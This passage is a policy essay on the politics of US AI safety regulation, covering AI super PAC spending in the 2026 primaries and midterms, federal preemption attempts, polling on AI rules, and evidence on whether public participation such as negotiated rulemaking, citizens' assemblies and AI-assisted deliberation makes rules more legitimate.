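In October 2025 David Sacks, who was advising President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". An established developer may profit from strict rules because complying with a complicated law costs a small company more, relative to its size, than a large one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had supported California's exemption for developers with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. That is a good answer about start-ups, but Anthropic may still prefer laws that require what it already does, since those cost it little.

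Supporters of strict rules, in turn, accuse investors of trying to buy a weak federal law that would override stronger state ones. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, blamed "a handful of oligarchs determined to prevent any check on their power". His bill's history gives the accusation some support, because Leading the Future backed the law only after Governor Hochul had persuaded legislators to weaken it.

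The text of a proposal is better evidence of industry capture than its supporters' motives, which cannot settle the argument because every AI company has money at stake in rules about its own products. A federal law with outside audits and large fines would be hard to call captured, even if Leading the Future endorsed it. Safety campaigners, meanwhile, could write a licensing scheme that would deserve suspicion because only three companies could afford it.

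### The defeat of Alex Bores

Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, entered the Democratic primary for the state's 12th Congressional District in October 2025. The district is so heavily Democratic that the primary winner was almost certain to win the seat. Leading the Future made Bores its first target.

It spent a little over $8 million against him. Estimates of what AI groups spent to support him vary with what they cover. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* gives about $13 million for Public First, and Stan's estimate is about $15 million. Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026) reports $19 million from all the groups that favour AI safety rules, including You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen.

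On June 23, 2026, Bores came second to Micah Lasher, a fellow Assembly member, who won with 39 percent of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act too, and he supports a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech, he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them.

The result is therefore very weak evidence of what voters thought of the law, because both leading candidates had sponsored it and the industry attacked only one of them.

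Commentators have explained Bores's defeat in several ways. NOTUS treats it as one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive race, and the group did set out to keep him out of Congress.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, thinks the attack backfired. He told Axios, in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. The attack ads probably made Bores better known, but he also had eight months to campaign and a lot of money spent on his behalf, so he might have gained most of that support anyway. Polls from the campaign don't help much because they conflict. *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* reports that each network gave Transformer a poll in March, and only Public First's had Bores ahead.

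Adam Kovacevich, head of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that neither side got what it wanted. Public First failed to elect a champion of AI regulation, and Leading the Future will face a congressman with much the same agenda as Bores. Kovacevich's reading fits the facts best. Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI, including the endorsement of retiring congressman Jerry Nadler and $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg.

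Leading the Future may have cared less about this seat than about scaring other politicians. Molly White, who tracks technology companies' political spending, told NPR before the vote that the networks wanted to send a message to candidates elsewhere. By that measure, the attack succeeded only if other legislators now avoid sponsoring AI bills. Some evidence suggests they don't. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won his race for the state Senate on the same day as the New York primary. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, and he had made the super PACs' money an issue in his campaign. In 2026, Illinois also adopted a law stricter than California's. But this fear is hard to observe, because legislators who are scared off never introduce a bill.

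Like the 2010 campaign against Iowa's judges, the attack on Bores was paid for by a few rich donors. But the Iowa donors were appealing to a majority that already agreed with them about same-sex marriage, and the AI investors seem to doubt they have one. Fortune (2026) found that AI and cryptocurrency groups' ads in the March 2026 Illinois Democratic primaries only occasionally alluded to those industries and focused mostly on promises to fight President Trump. If the groups' consultants had thought Democratic voters disliked AI rules, they would presumably have said more about the rules.

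### The November 2026 elections

Over the whole election cycle, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Their early results looked strong. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, and only one had lost. Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost.

Most of these candidates would probably have won without help. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that super PACs raise their win rates by giving modest sums to near-certain winners. Fairshake claimed a success rate of roughly 92 percent in 2026. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Donations to safe candidates may still gain their goodwill.

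The AI networks became more cautious after New York. They had put $50.7 million into the primaries, but shortly before the November vote, Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats.

*Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists the competitive races in which AI groups had spent money, counting primary spending.

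| Race | AI group and spending | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, $4.1 to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Collins lost |
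| Iowa, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (Republican) | Hinson lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | Marques lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her later | Buckhout lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in the primary | Ricketts won |
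| Colorado, 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican); You Can Push Back, $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (Democrat) in the primary | Rutinel won |

(Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group, and Guardrails Alliance is a super PAC of technology workers and activists who want stronger rules. The lower South Carolina figure is White's and the higher one is Stan's.)

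Public First's description of the results as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" is too strong, because its own candidate in Alabama also lost. Most Republicans in close races lost whichever AI network supported them. Democrats had a very good year and won both chambers of Congress. They also did about four points better nationally than the polls had suggested, according to *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* (Yglesias, 2026). Showing that AI money hurt these Republicans would require comparing them with similar Republicans who received none.

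AI did matter to some voters because of data centres. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger about them helped Democrats in key races, and Graham's opponent in South Carolina called her "Data Center Darline". On election day, voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. This is strong evidence that people dislike living near data centres, but much weaker evidence about their views on safety rules. As with Ontario's wind turbines, the neighbours bear most of the burden, and someone can vote against a data centre without having any opinion on incident reports or audits.

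OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Companies can still influence Congress more quietly through lobbying, which doesn't require voters to agree with them. OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent company Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia spent a combined $50.9 million lobbying Congress in 2025, though only part of that would have concerned AI safety.

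### Attempts to block state laws

Politicians who try to stop states from regulating AI may also provoke opposition. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal money for broadband. Forty state attorneys general objected to the House's ban, and seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to drop the ban. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a weaker version with Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then withdrew her support. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

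The vote count makes the Senate look more united than it was. Cruz, the ban's leading advocate, voted to remove it after the deal had collapsed. In November, Republicans again sought support for language that would block state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). That attempt also failed.

President Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome, and he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. He also asked for a proposed federal law, because a president cannot cancel state laws by order.

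States kept enacting AI laws after the order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later the same month, and Illinois followed with its own law in 2026. Colorado replaced its act after the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against it, but the state's leaders had promised to rewrite it long before the order.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a compromise in a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and, in return, require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws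 for 3 years*, 2026). Because the suspension covers laws about AI development (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026), it would probably affect California's and New York's laws more than Colorado's, which mainly concerns how organisations use AI.

The draft offered much more than the 2025 ban had, but labour unions and consumer advocates still objected immediately, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

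These attempts led opponents to organise. Public First was founded to oppose Leading the Future, and Anthropic gave its $20 million partly to resist a federal freeze on state laws. Kovacevich thinks Leading the Future was itself a response to Anthropic's support for such laws.

Preemption also takes power from governors, attorneys general and state legislators. They are a small, well-organised group with a lot to lose, which makes them likely opponents under Patashnik's theory. Seventeen Republican governors opposed their own party's leaders in Congress over preemption.

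It is harder to show that preemption caused a public backlash. That would require surveying the same people before and after the Senate vote or the executive order, and the polls on AI mostly cover other topics. People were already worried about AI, so preemption alone cannot explain their later hostility.

### Where federal legislation stands

By early December 2026, Congress had passed neither preemption nor a general AI safety law. By September, members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Bills still unpassed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse.

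The Democrats will then control both chambers. The House Republican leader, Steve Scalise, told CNBC in July that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do", but his party will no longer set the agenda. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive, although the new Congress might pass a federal standard. A federal AI law will almost certainly need support from both parties, because President Trump can veto bills until January 2029 and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

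The two parties might agree on a federal floor, which sets minimum duties and lets states add stricter ones. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, told CNBC that members of both parties disapprove of "preempting with nothing", and that many Democrats had recently backed a children's online safety bill with a federal floor for privacy. Leading the Future wants the federal standard to also set the maximum, because with only a floor, companies could face up to fifty sets of extra duties.

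### What people say they want

Pollsters have asked Americans several questions about AI, only some of which concern rules. Rogelberg cites an NBC News poll, and Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites one by Quinnipiac University. AP-NORC published its own results in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Gallup worked with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that studies technology and national security.

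| Poll | Date | Subject of the question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup | Spring 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% for keeping rules, 9% for speed |
| NBC News | March 2026 | Whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 57% of voters said they do |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% somewhat or very concerned |
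| AP-NORC | Published October 2026 | Whether AI is developing too fast or too slowly | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |

The Gallup question is the most useful of these because respondents had to choose between rules and speed. The other three measure worry. A worried person may want strict rules but may also think the government would write bad ones. Quinnipiac's 73 percent also combines people who are very concerned with those who are only somewhat concerned.

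Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, also asked people what kind of rules they wanted. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They first asked "to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation", on a scale from 1 to 7. The average answer was above the midpoint in every country.

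Next came a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random. This lets researchers work out how much each feature affects the choice. Everyone saw nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The proposals differed in three ways:

- whether the rules would strengthen people's safety against AI harms or strengthen technological innovation in AI;
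- whether government authorities or technology firms would develop them;
- whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. They also preferred government to firms, and international rules to national ones, but those gaps were about a quarter as large.

The 12-point gap slightly understates how often safety won a direct contest. Each feature was the same in both proposals about 43 percent of the time, and in those pairs it could not affect the choice. If p is the share of people who chose safety in the other 57 percent of pairs, then

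0.57 × (p − (1 − p)) = 0.12

and p is about 0.61. So when one proposal promised safety and the other innovation, people chose safety roughly 61 percent of the time. That is a clear preference, but nearly two in five choices went the other way.

Americans' answers broadly matched the overall pattern, except that they had no clear preference between national and international rules. In China, the preference for safety was too small to be statistically significant. People with high incomes, higher education and professional or managerial jobs cared less about safety relative to innovation than others did. Legislators and their advisers mostly belong to that group, so they may underestimate how much voters want safety.

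Lundgren and Tallberg argue that rules which match public preferences are more likely to last. Their experiment tested which proposals people prefer, but not whether people would defend a rule after it passed. Ontario's wind policy is a reason for caution about their claim, since the government froze new projects despite broad public support.

### How firm is the support?

Few Americans seem to treat AI as a priority when they vote. Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues in 2026, and AI ranked 29th, although its importance had risen the most. Politicians can therefore ignore the majority's view with little political risk for now, while the companies that would have to comply follow the issue closely. Other safety rules are vulnerable for the same reason, because a few companies bear the costs while the benefits are spread across the public. This imbalance could change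 quickly after a serious accident.

Party differences are small so far. In Gallup's poll, 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans wanted to keep safety rules even if that meant developing AI more slowly. AP-NORC found majorities in both parties who thought AI was developing too fast. Lundgren and Tallberg found that left-right ideology affected neither support for regulation nor the kind of rules people wanted. Canadians divided far more sharply by party over carbon pricing.

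The parties may still divide over AI rules. Trump administration officials have attacked Colorado's old act as "woke", and Republican voters may come to see other AI laws the same way if their leaders keep repeating the charge. A federal law that President Trump signed would be harder to dismiss as a Democratic project.

The polls provide much less evidence about whether people would accept the drawbacks of AI rules. None of Lundgren and Tallberg's proposals included a drawback, such as higher bills or the loss of a free chatbot. Gallup did mention one, slower development, but the 64 percent of Americans who think AI is developing too fast might welcome that. Pollsters could learn more by asking whether people would keep a rule that made a service they used more expensive or delayed a new medicine.

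Support for rules in general can also drop when pollsters describe a particular law. In the summer of 2024, two organisations asked Californians about SB 1047, the AI safety bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found 59 to 70 percent support across three polls. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28 percent in support and 46 percent against. The Chamber told respondents that the bill would create a new state agency, could cost small start-ups tens of millions of dollars in fines, and might drive jobs out of California.

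The Chamber's poll was badly slanted, so its result is a poor estimate of what Californians thought. But its wording shows how the bill's opponents might have argued in a real campaign. Most people probably knew little about SB 1047 and relied on the pollster's description. Opponents of a new AI law could try the same arguments on voters who told Gallup they wanted safety rules.

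## Can public participation make AI rules more legitimate?

Many of the people who told Gallup they wanted to keep AI safety rules had probably never read one. A government that wants firmer support can involve the public in making a rule, so that people hear the arguments early and see the result as partly their own. Participants usually like the experience, but there is much less evidence that their involvement makes everyone else more willing to accept the rule. A government that asks for advice and then ignores it may also become less popular than if it had never asked.

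### Four ways to take part

US agencies usually make rules through notice and comment. An agency publishes a draft, anyone may send written comments, and the agency must respond to the important ones before it finishes the rule. Colorado's attorney general has used a similar procedure for the state's 2026 AI act.

Negotiated rulemaking begins before the agency has written a proposal. The agency invites representatives of the groups the rule will affect, and they trade concessions until they have a draft they can all accept, as the Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* explains. The agency then publishes a proposal for comment as usual.

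A mini-public is a group of citizens chosen by lot to study an issue and make recommendations. Larger ones are often called citizens' assemblies. In a referendum, every voter can take part, but only by answering a question somebody else wrote.

| Form | Who takes part | Power over the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice and comment | Anyone who writes in | The agency must consider comments but makes the decision |
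| Negotiated rulemaking | Usually 15 to 25 representatives of affected groups | They write a draft, which the agency may change |
| Mini-public | Usually between a few dozen and a few hundred citizens | Normally advisory |
| Referendum | All voters who turn out | Binding or advisory, usually a choice between yes and no |

(California's expert group on frontier AI fits none of these, because the governor chose its leaders for their expertise.)

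### The dispute over negotiated rulemaking

Supporters of negotiated rulemaking promised it would produce rules faster and keep them out of court. Coglianese tested both promises in *Assessing Consensus* (1997). By the end of 1996, US federal agencies had completed only 35 negotiated rules, fewer than one in a thousand of the final rules they had issued since 1983. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had made 12 of the 35, so he compared those with its other rules.

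| | Negotiated EPA rules | Other figures for EPA rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time to complete | 1,013 days (2.8 years) | 1,108 days (3.0 years) |
| Share challenged in court | 6 of 12 (50%) | 26% of all rules; 35% of significant rules under two major laws |

Even the small time saving may not be real. Coglianese measured from the date the agency announced that it would negotiate, which left out earlier preparation. For four of the rules, the average time calculated from internal agency files was 131 days longer than under his method, and the apparent saving was only 95 days.

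Supporters expected a large drop in lawsuits because they thought 80 percent of EPA rules ended up in court. Coglianese traced that figure to speeches by William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the agency, and found no analysis to support it.

Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation increases lawsuits. If negotiation made no difference and each rule had a 35 percent chance of being challenged in court, six or more of the twelve would be challenged about one time in five. But the figures don't support the claim that negotiation prevents lawsuits.

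The EPA's rule on cleaner gasoline shows that a negotiated agreement can still meet lawsuits and complaints from the public. Car makers, oil companies, fuel producers and environmental groups reached what one report called a "nearly litigation-proof agreement". Within ten days of the final rule, the American Petroleum Institute and Texaco had sued over a provision to publish data about individual refiners. A trade association of tank-truck companies, which had no representative in the talks, sued because the rule made its members liable for bad fuel. Drivers, who had also been left out of the talks, then complained of headaches, dizziness and higher prices. An agreement among organisations gave them little reason to accept the fuel.

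Philip Harter, who had helped develop negotiated rulemaking, said that Coglianese had used the wrong dates and counted an abandoned negotiation as a finished one. Harter calculated that negotiation cut rulemaking time by about 32 percent. He also argued that none of the rules challenged in court matched what the negotiators had agreed, so the EPA's changes might have provoked the lawsuits. Coglianese (2001), in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, replied that the evidence did not support these criticisms. Even if Harter was right about the lawsuits, an agency could still alter a deal after companies had made their concessions.

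Cornelius Kerwin and Laura Langbein studied what participants thought of EPA rulemaking. They interviewed about 100 people who had taken part in eight negotiated rulemakings and about 50 who had taken part in six ordinary ones. They asked both groups the same questions and did not ask anyone to compare the two procedures.

*Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein, 2000) reports that people who negotiated a rule were more satisfied with the final version than people involved in ordinary rulemaking, even after accounting for the kind of rule, the participant's organisation and how much it stood to gain. Of the negotiators, 62 percent said they had learned about the issue, the technical questions or other groups' positions, compared with 17 percent of those involved in ordinary rulemaking. Negotiated and ordinary rules ended up in court about equally often.

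The two sets of findings are compatible because a company can like the negotiations, approve of most of the rule and still sue over one clause. Freeman and Langbein say negotiation produces a "legitimacy benefit", but they define legitimacy as how acceptable the rule is to the people who helped develop it, and nobody asked the drivers for their views. The EPA also chose which rules to negotiate, and people who distrusted the process could stay away, so some of the extra satisfaction may reflect who took part.

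### Do mini-publics persuade people who were not there?

Almost no one takes part in a mini-public, so it can make a rule more legitimate only if it impresses people who read about it. Researchers test this with hypothetical decisions, much like those in the Swedish experiments on fair procedure.

*Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere, 2023) tested how mini-publics affect political support among 3,102 people in Belgium. People expressed more support when the government adopted a mini-public's recommendations in full than when politicians decided alone. They expressed less support when the government did not adopt the recommendations than when there was no mini-public.

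The public does not seem to want citizens' forums to have the final say. *Catching the 'Deliberative Wave'?* (2023), by Saskia Goldberg and André Bächtiger, reports an experiment with more than 2,000 people in Germany, who were fairly reluctant to give such forums much power. This is a problem for governments, because a government that keeps the right to reject a forum's recommendations will sometimes use it, and may lose support when it does.

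There is less evidence about people on the losing side. In *Process vs. Outcome?* (2022), Hannah Werner and Sofie Marien argued that researchers should compare losers with other losers, since hardly any procedure will make losers as happy as winners. They found that people who lost after a participatory process judged it fairer than people who lost when representatives decided alone. That is encouraging, but judging a process fair is only part of accepting its result. In the Swedish experiments, people also considered a referendum fairer, but it did little to make them accept the outcome.

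### Ireland's assembly and France's convention

Ireland's constitution had protected the "right to life of the unborn" since 1983, which made nearly all abortions illegal. In 2016 the government set up an assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by the judge Mary Laffoy. The members heard from doctors, lawyers, ethicists and campaigners over five weekends. In April 2017, 64 percent of those voting recommended allowing abortion for any reason, most of them with a time limit. A parliamentary committee then studied the recommendations, and the government called a referendum.

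On May 25, 2018, 66 percent of Irish voters chose to remove the constitutional ban on abortion. The main campaign against the change conceded the next morning, although it promised to keep opposing abortion. This is a notable case of the losing side accepting a result on an issue about which people had strong moral convictions.

The referendum probably deserves more of the credit than the assembly. People on the losing side could see that two-thirds of voters disagreed with them, which an assembly of 99 people could not have shown. In exit polls, about three-quarters of voters said they had decided before the campaign. The assembly mattered more to politicians, many of whom had been afraid of the issue, because it showed them that a cross-section of the public would go further than they had expected.

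Ireland also shows that an assembly cannot guarantee a result. After another assembly recommended changes on family and care, the government weakened the care proposal and put an amendment on each subject to a vote in March 2024. Voters rejected both, with 68 percent against the family amendment and 74 percent against the care amendment.

France set up its convention on climate policy in response to the yellow vest protests, which had started over a rise in fuel tax. From October 2019, 150 citizens chosen by lot worked out how to cut the country's emissions by at least 40 percent from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. President Macron promised to send their proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or straight into regulations.

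The convention made 149 proposals in June 2020, and Macron immediately rejected three. The government and parliament then weakened or dropped many others. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the 2021 climate law set the limit at two and a half hours. When the members met to judge the government's response, they gave it an average score of 3.3 out of 10.

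Macron made things worse by promising the members that he would not filter their work. A government can reasonably reject some of 149 proposals that affect the whole economy, especially since nobody had elected the members. But after his promise, ordinary political compromise looked like breaking his word.

The two countries gave their assemblies very different tasks. Ireland's recommendations on abortion led to a single yes-or-no referendum. France's convention made proposals that threatened the profits of airlines, car makers and builders. These industries could lobby against each proposal separately, and the public never voted on the package. A broad AI law would be more like the French case because it would impose many duties and face opposition from a well-organised industry.

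### Taiwan's assembly on online fraud

Taiwan is one of the few places where a mini-public has dealt with a problem caused partly by AI and a law soon followed. Scammers were buying online ads in which well-known people, sometimes in AI-generated videos, seemed to recommend investments. In early 2024 the digital ministry invited 200,000 randomly selected people by text message to discuss the problem. About 450 met online on March 23, in small groups on a platform that managed the discussion automatically.

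Large majorities favoured making platforms check who was paying for advertisements and take more responsibility for fraudulent ones. In July 2024 the legislature passed an anti-fraud law with similar duties. Large platforms must verify advertisers, remove fraudulent advertisements quickly once the authorities notify them, and disclose when an advertisement contains an AI-generated likeness of a person. A platform that fails to act can be liable for victims' losses.

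It is hard to tell how much the assembly contributed. Taiwan had already tightened its rules on investment advertisements in 2023, and nearly everyone already opposed fraud. The people who answered a text message may also have cared more about the problem than those who did not. I know of no survey comparing acceptance of the law between people who had heard of the assembly and people who had not. But Taiwan does show that a government can hold a large discussion within weeks and pass a law within months, which answers the complaint that participation is too slow for AI.

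### Can AI help losers accept a decision?

*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could make people more willing to accept decisions they opposed. The researchers recruited 181 Americans through a website that pays research participants and gave them three proposals: a $30 minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and a strong preference for domestic applicants.

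The researchers gave about half the participants a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI system about their lives and opinions. They showed about half a chart that placed other participants by how strongly an AI model predicted they would support the proposal. Those who saw the chart could click on a person to hear recorded parts of that person's interview. Some people got both, some got one, and some got neither. After voting on each proposal, everyone learned that the decision had gone against them.

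The chart had large effects on some answers. The figures below are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread. An effect of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

| What people reported | Effect of the chart |
| --- | --- |
| Understanding how the group decided | 0.77 |
| Trust in the process | 0.71 |
| Willingness to abide by the decision | 0.34 |
| Feeling that their voice counted | 0.29 |
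| Support for the policy itself | 0.10, not statistically significant |

Of these, willingness to abide by the decision is closest to losers' consent, but the evidence that it rose is weak (p = 0.06, just missing the usual 0.05 cutoff). Trust rose about twice as much as willingness did.

These figures are for people who had not done the interview. Among those who had, the chart raised trust by only about 0.18 (0.71 − 0.53). The interview made people feel more heard, but Fulay and colleagues suggest that it may also have given them more of a stake in the result, so losing hurt more. This is a serious weakness because a real system would need interviews to fill the chart.

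The comparison also favored the chart, because people who did not see it learned the outcome with almost no explanation. Several said they wanted to see the numbers or the reasons, and a page with the vote count and two short arguments might have done nearly as well as the chart. The researchers also chose which profiles people saw, so that the crowd always seemed to disagree with each participant. This was a sensible way to study how people react to losing, but a government that selected profiles this way would deserve the public's distrust.

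### AI agents that speak for people

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) let AI systems take part on people's behalf. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, asked 746 Americans to help divide a budget among four priorities on AI safety topics. For privacy, one priority was limiting government surveillance.

Each person tried three procedures in random order. In one, they joined a written discussion with four AI agents that played invented people. In another, an agent interviewed them and then took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the policy by itself. On a scale of 1 to 10, people rated speaking for themselves 7.6 on average, having an agent speak for them 6.9, and the single model 6.1.

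The study's summary gives a more favourable result, that agents closed 68 percent of the satisfaction gap between the single model and direct participation, but that figure comes from one questionnaire. On the 10-point scale, agents closed just over half of the gap (0.8 of 1.5 points). They did better on fairness, where people's ratings of having an agent and of speaking for themselves did not differ significantly.

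Before involving real people, the researchers ran 5,947 discussions among agents that represented simulated people, to see what gave an agent influence. They measured how close the group's budget came to the one each person wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (|p₁ − g₁| + |p₂ − g₂| + |p₃ − g₃| + |p₄ − g₄|)

Here p is the percentage the person wanted for each priority and g is the percentage the group chose. Someone who wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, in a group that chose 25 percent for each, would score 100 − ½ × (15 + 5 + 5 + 15) = 80.

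Agents moved the budget closer to their person's wishes when that person told them to write longer messages, be less cooperative or ask for specific numbers. Agents had more influence if they spoke later, and so did those that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rather than on four competing models. Someone who knew these tricks, or could afford a better model, would therefore have more say than other people. Participants seem to have understood the danger, as 80 percent were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

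The study's larger limitation for legitimacy is that nobody really lost anything. The budgets were imaginary, and each discussion included at most one real person. People split evenly when Anthis and colleagues asked them to compare having an agent with a discussion among humans. An agent also cannot change its owner's mind. People changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they spoke for themselves and 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. The difference is small, but hearing the other side is a large part of a citizens' assembly's purpose.

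### Abiri's three principles

Abiri proposes three principles for making AI governance more legitimate. Integration means having institutions whose authority people already recognise, such as legislatures and agencies, make decisions about AI. Familiarity means explaining rules in forms people know and in plain, stable language, so that they can predict how the rules will affect them. Contestation means giving people a way to challenge a decision, with an impartial reviewer, a published timetable and a remedy that fixes the problem.

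He focuses on AI systems and their makers. He suggests that a public body, rather than Anthropic or OpenAI, could write the "constitution" that guides a model's behaviour, and that mini-publics could contribute. The principles need some adjustment before they apply to laws on AI.

Nearly every statute meets the test of integration because an elected legislature passed it. Colorado's 2024 act met the test but never took effect. The test is more useful for the parts of AI law that legislatures leave to others. In the EU, standards bodies that few citizens have heard of decide much of what the AI Act requires. In California, large developers decide much of what the state's law requires of them when they write their own safety frameworks.

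The idea of familiarity applies well to laws that affect many organisations. Abiri warns that people cannot learn rules whose terms keep changing, and employers in Colorado have had to keep track of two acts, two changes of date and two drafts of the detailed rules. Familiarity matters less for frontier developers, which can hire lawyers to track every amendment.

Contestation is the hardest principle to transfer to lawmaking. Someone refused a loan by a bank's software may have no way to challenge the decision, so a right of review gives them something new. Opponents of a law can already go to court, lobby for amendments and campaign at the next election. More chances to challenge the law could lead some of them to accept it, but could also help a rich company delay it. The principle works better for a regulator's decisions about individual companies, which resemble a bank's decision about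 a borrower.

Abiri also cites a survey experiment in China in which legal form alone made policies, even online censorship, seem more legitimate, though fair treatment had a larger effect. He concludes that public rules and orderly procedures can help AI governance. The result is also a reason for caution, because people may accept a bad policy.

### Ignored advice, powerful groups and technical questions

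Abiri would require a government to either adopt a mini-public's recommendations or explain why not. This seems a sensible response to the Belgian experiment and the French convention, but nobody has shown that explaining a rejection prevents the loss of support. IHRB, a human rights organisation, argues in *AI backlash is brewing* (2026) that people who live near planned data centres are often consulted but rarely feel heard, though it offers no data on how common this is. If IHRB is right, more meetings will not help unless residents can change something about the project.

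Organised groups can also dominate participation. When the US communications regulator asked for comments on internet rules in 2017, it received about 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 8.5 million from a campaign funded by the broadband industry. AI makes it easier to write millions of comments that all look different, so the number of comments is now a very poor measure of public opinion.

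A related problem with negotiation is unequal influence. In the EPA negotiations, 41 percent of environmental representatives thought they had little or no influence on the draft, compared with 8 percent of general business representatives. Freeman and Langbein point out that ordinary rulemaking had the same imbalance. However, *Responsive bureaus, equity, and regulatory negotiation* (Langbein, 2002) found that the outcomes of negotiated rules may be more unequal than those of ordinary rules. Choosing participants by lot makes it much harder for an industry to fill the group with its own representatives, although whoever picks the expert speakers still has a lot of influence.

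Some people doubt that ordinary citizens can judge technical questions about AI safety. The Irish assembly partly answers this doubt, because its members had to deal with difficult medical and legal evidence. The EPA negotiators also learned a lot, though several struggled with the volume of technical information. Citizens are probably better placed to decide how much risk is acceptable, or whether safety is worth a slower release, than to design a test for dangerous capabilities.

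But technical and political questions are hard to separate. The threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in California's law is a technical figure that also helps decide which companies have to comply. Anthis and colleagues suggest that AI agents could represent people in discussions that are too technical for them or that depend on confidential information, but their experiment did not test either case. A citizen who could not follow the discussion, or was not allowed to see it, would have no way to tell whether her agent had argued well for her.

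## How should an AI safety rule be designed and passed if it is to last?

A later government can weaken or repeal an AI safety rule, no matter how much the public helped to write it. Research on how long American laws, programmes and executive orders last suggests that campaigners should seek a statute rather than an executive order when they can. It offers much less guidance on what the statute should contain.

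### How long laws, programmes and orders last

Government programmes are most vulnerable when they are new. Patashnik mentioned a yearly risk of 4 to 5 percent to the Niskanen Center, a figure from a study by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell. At that rate, 60 to 66 percent of programmes would get through their first decade intact.

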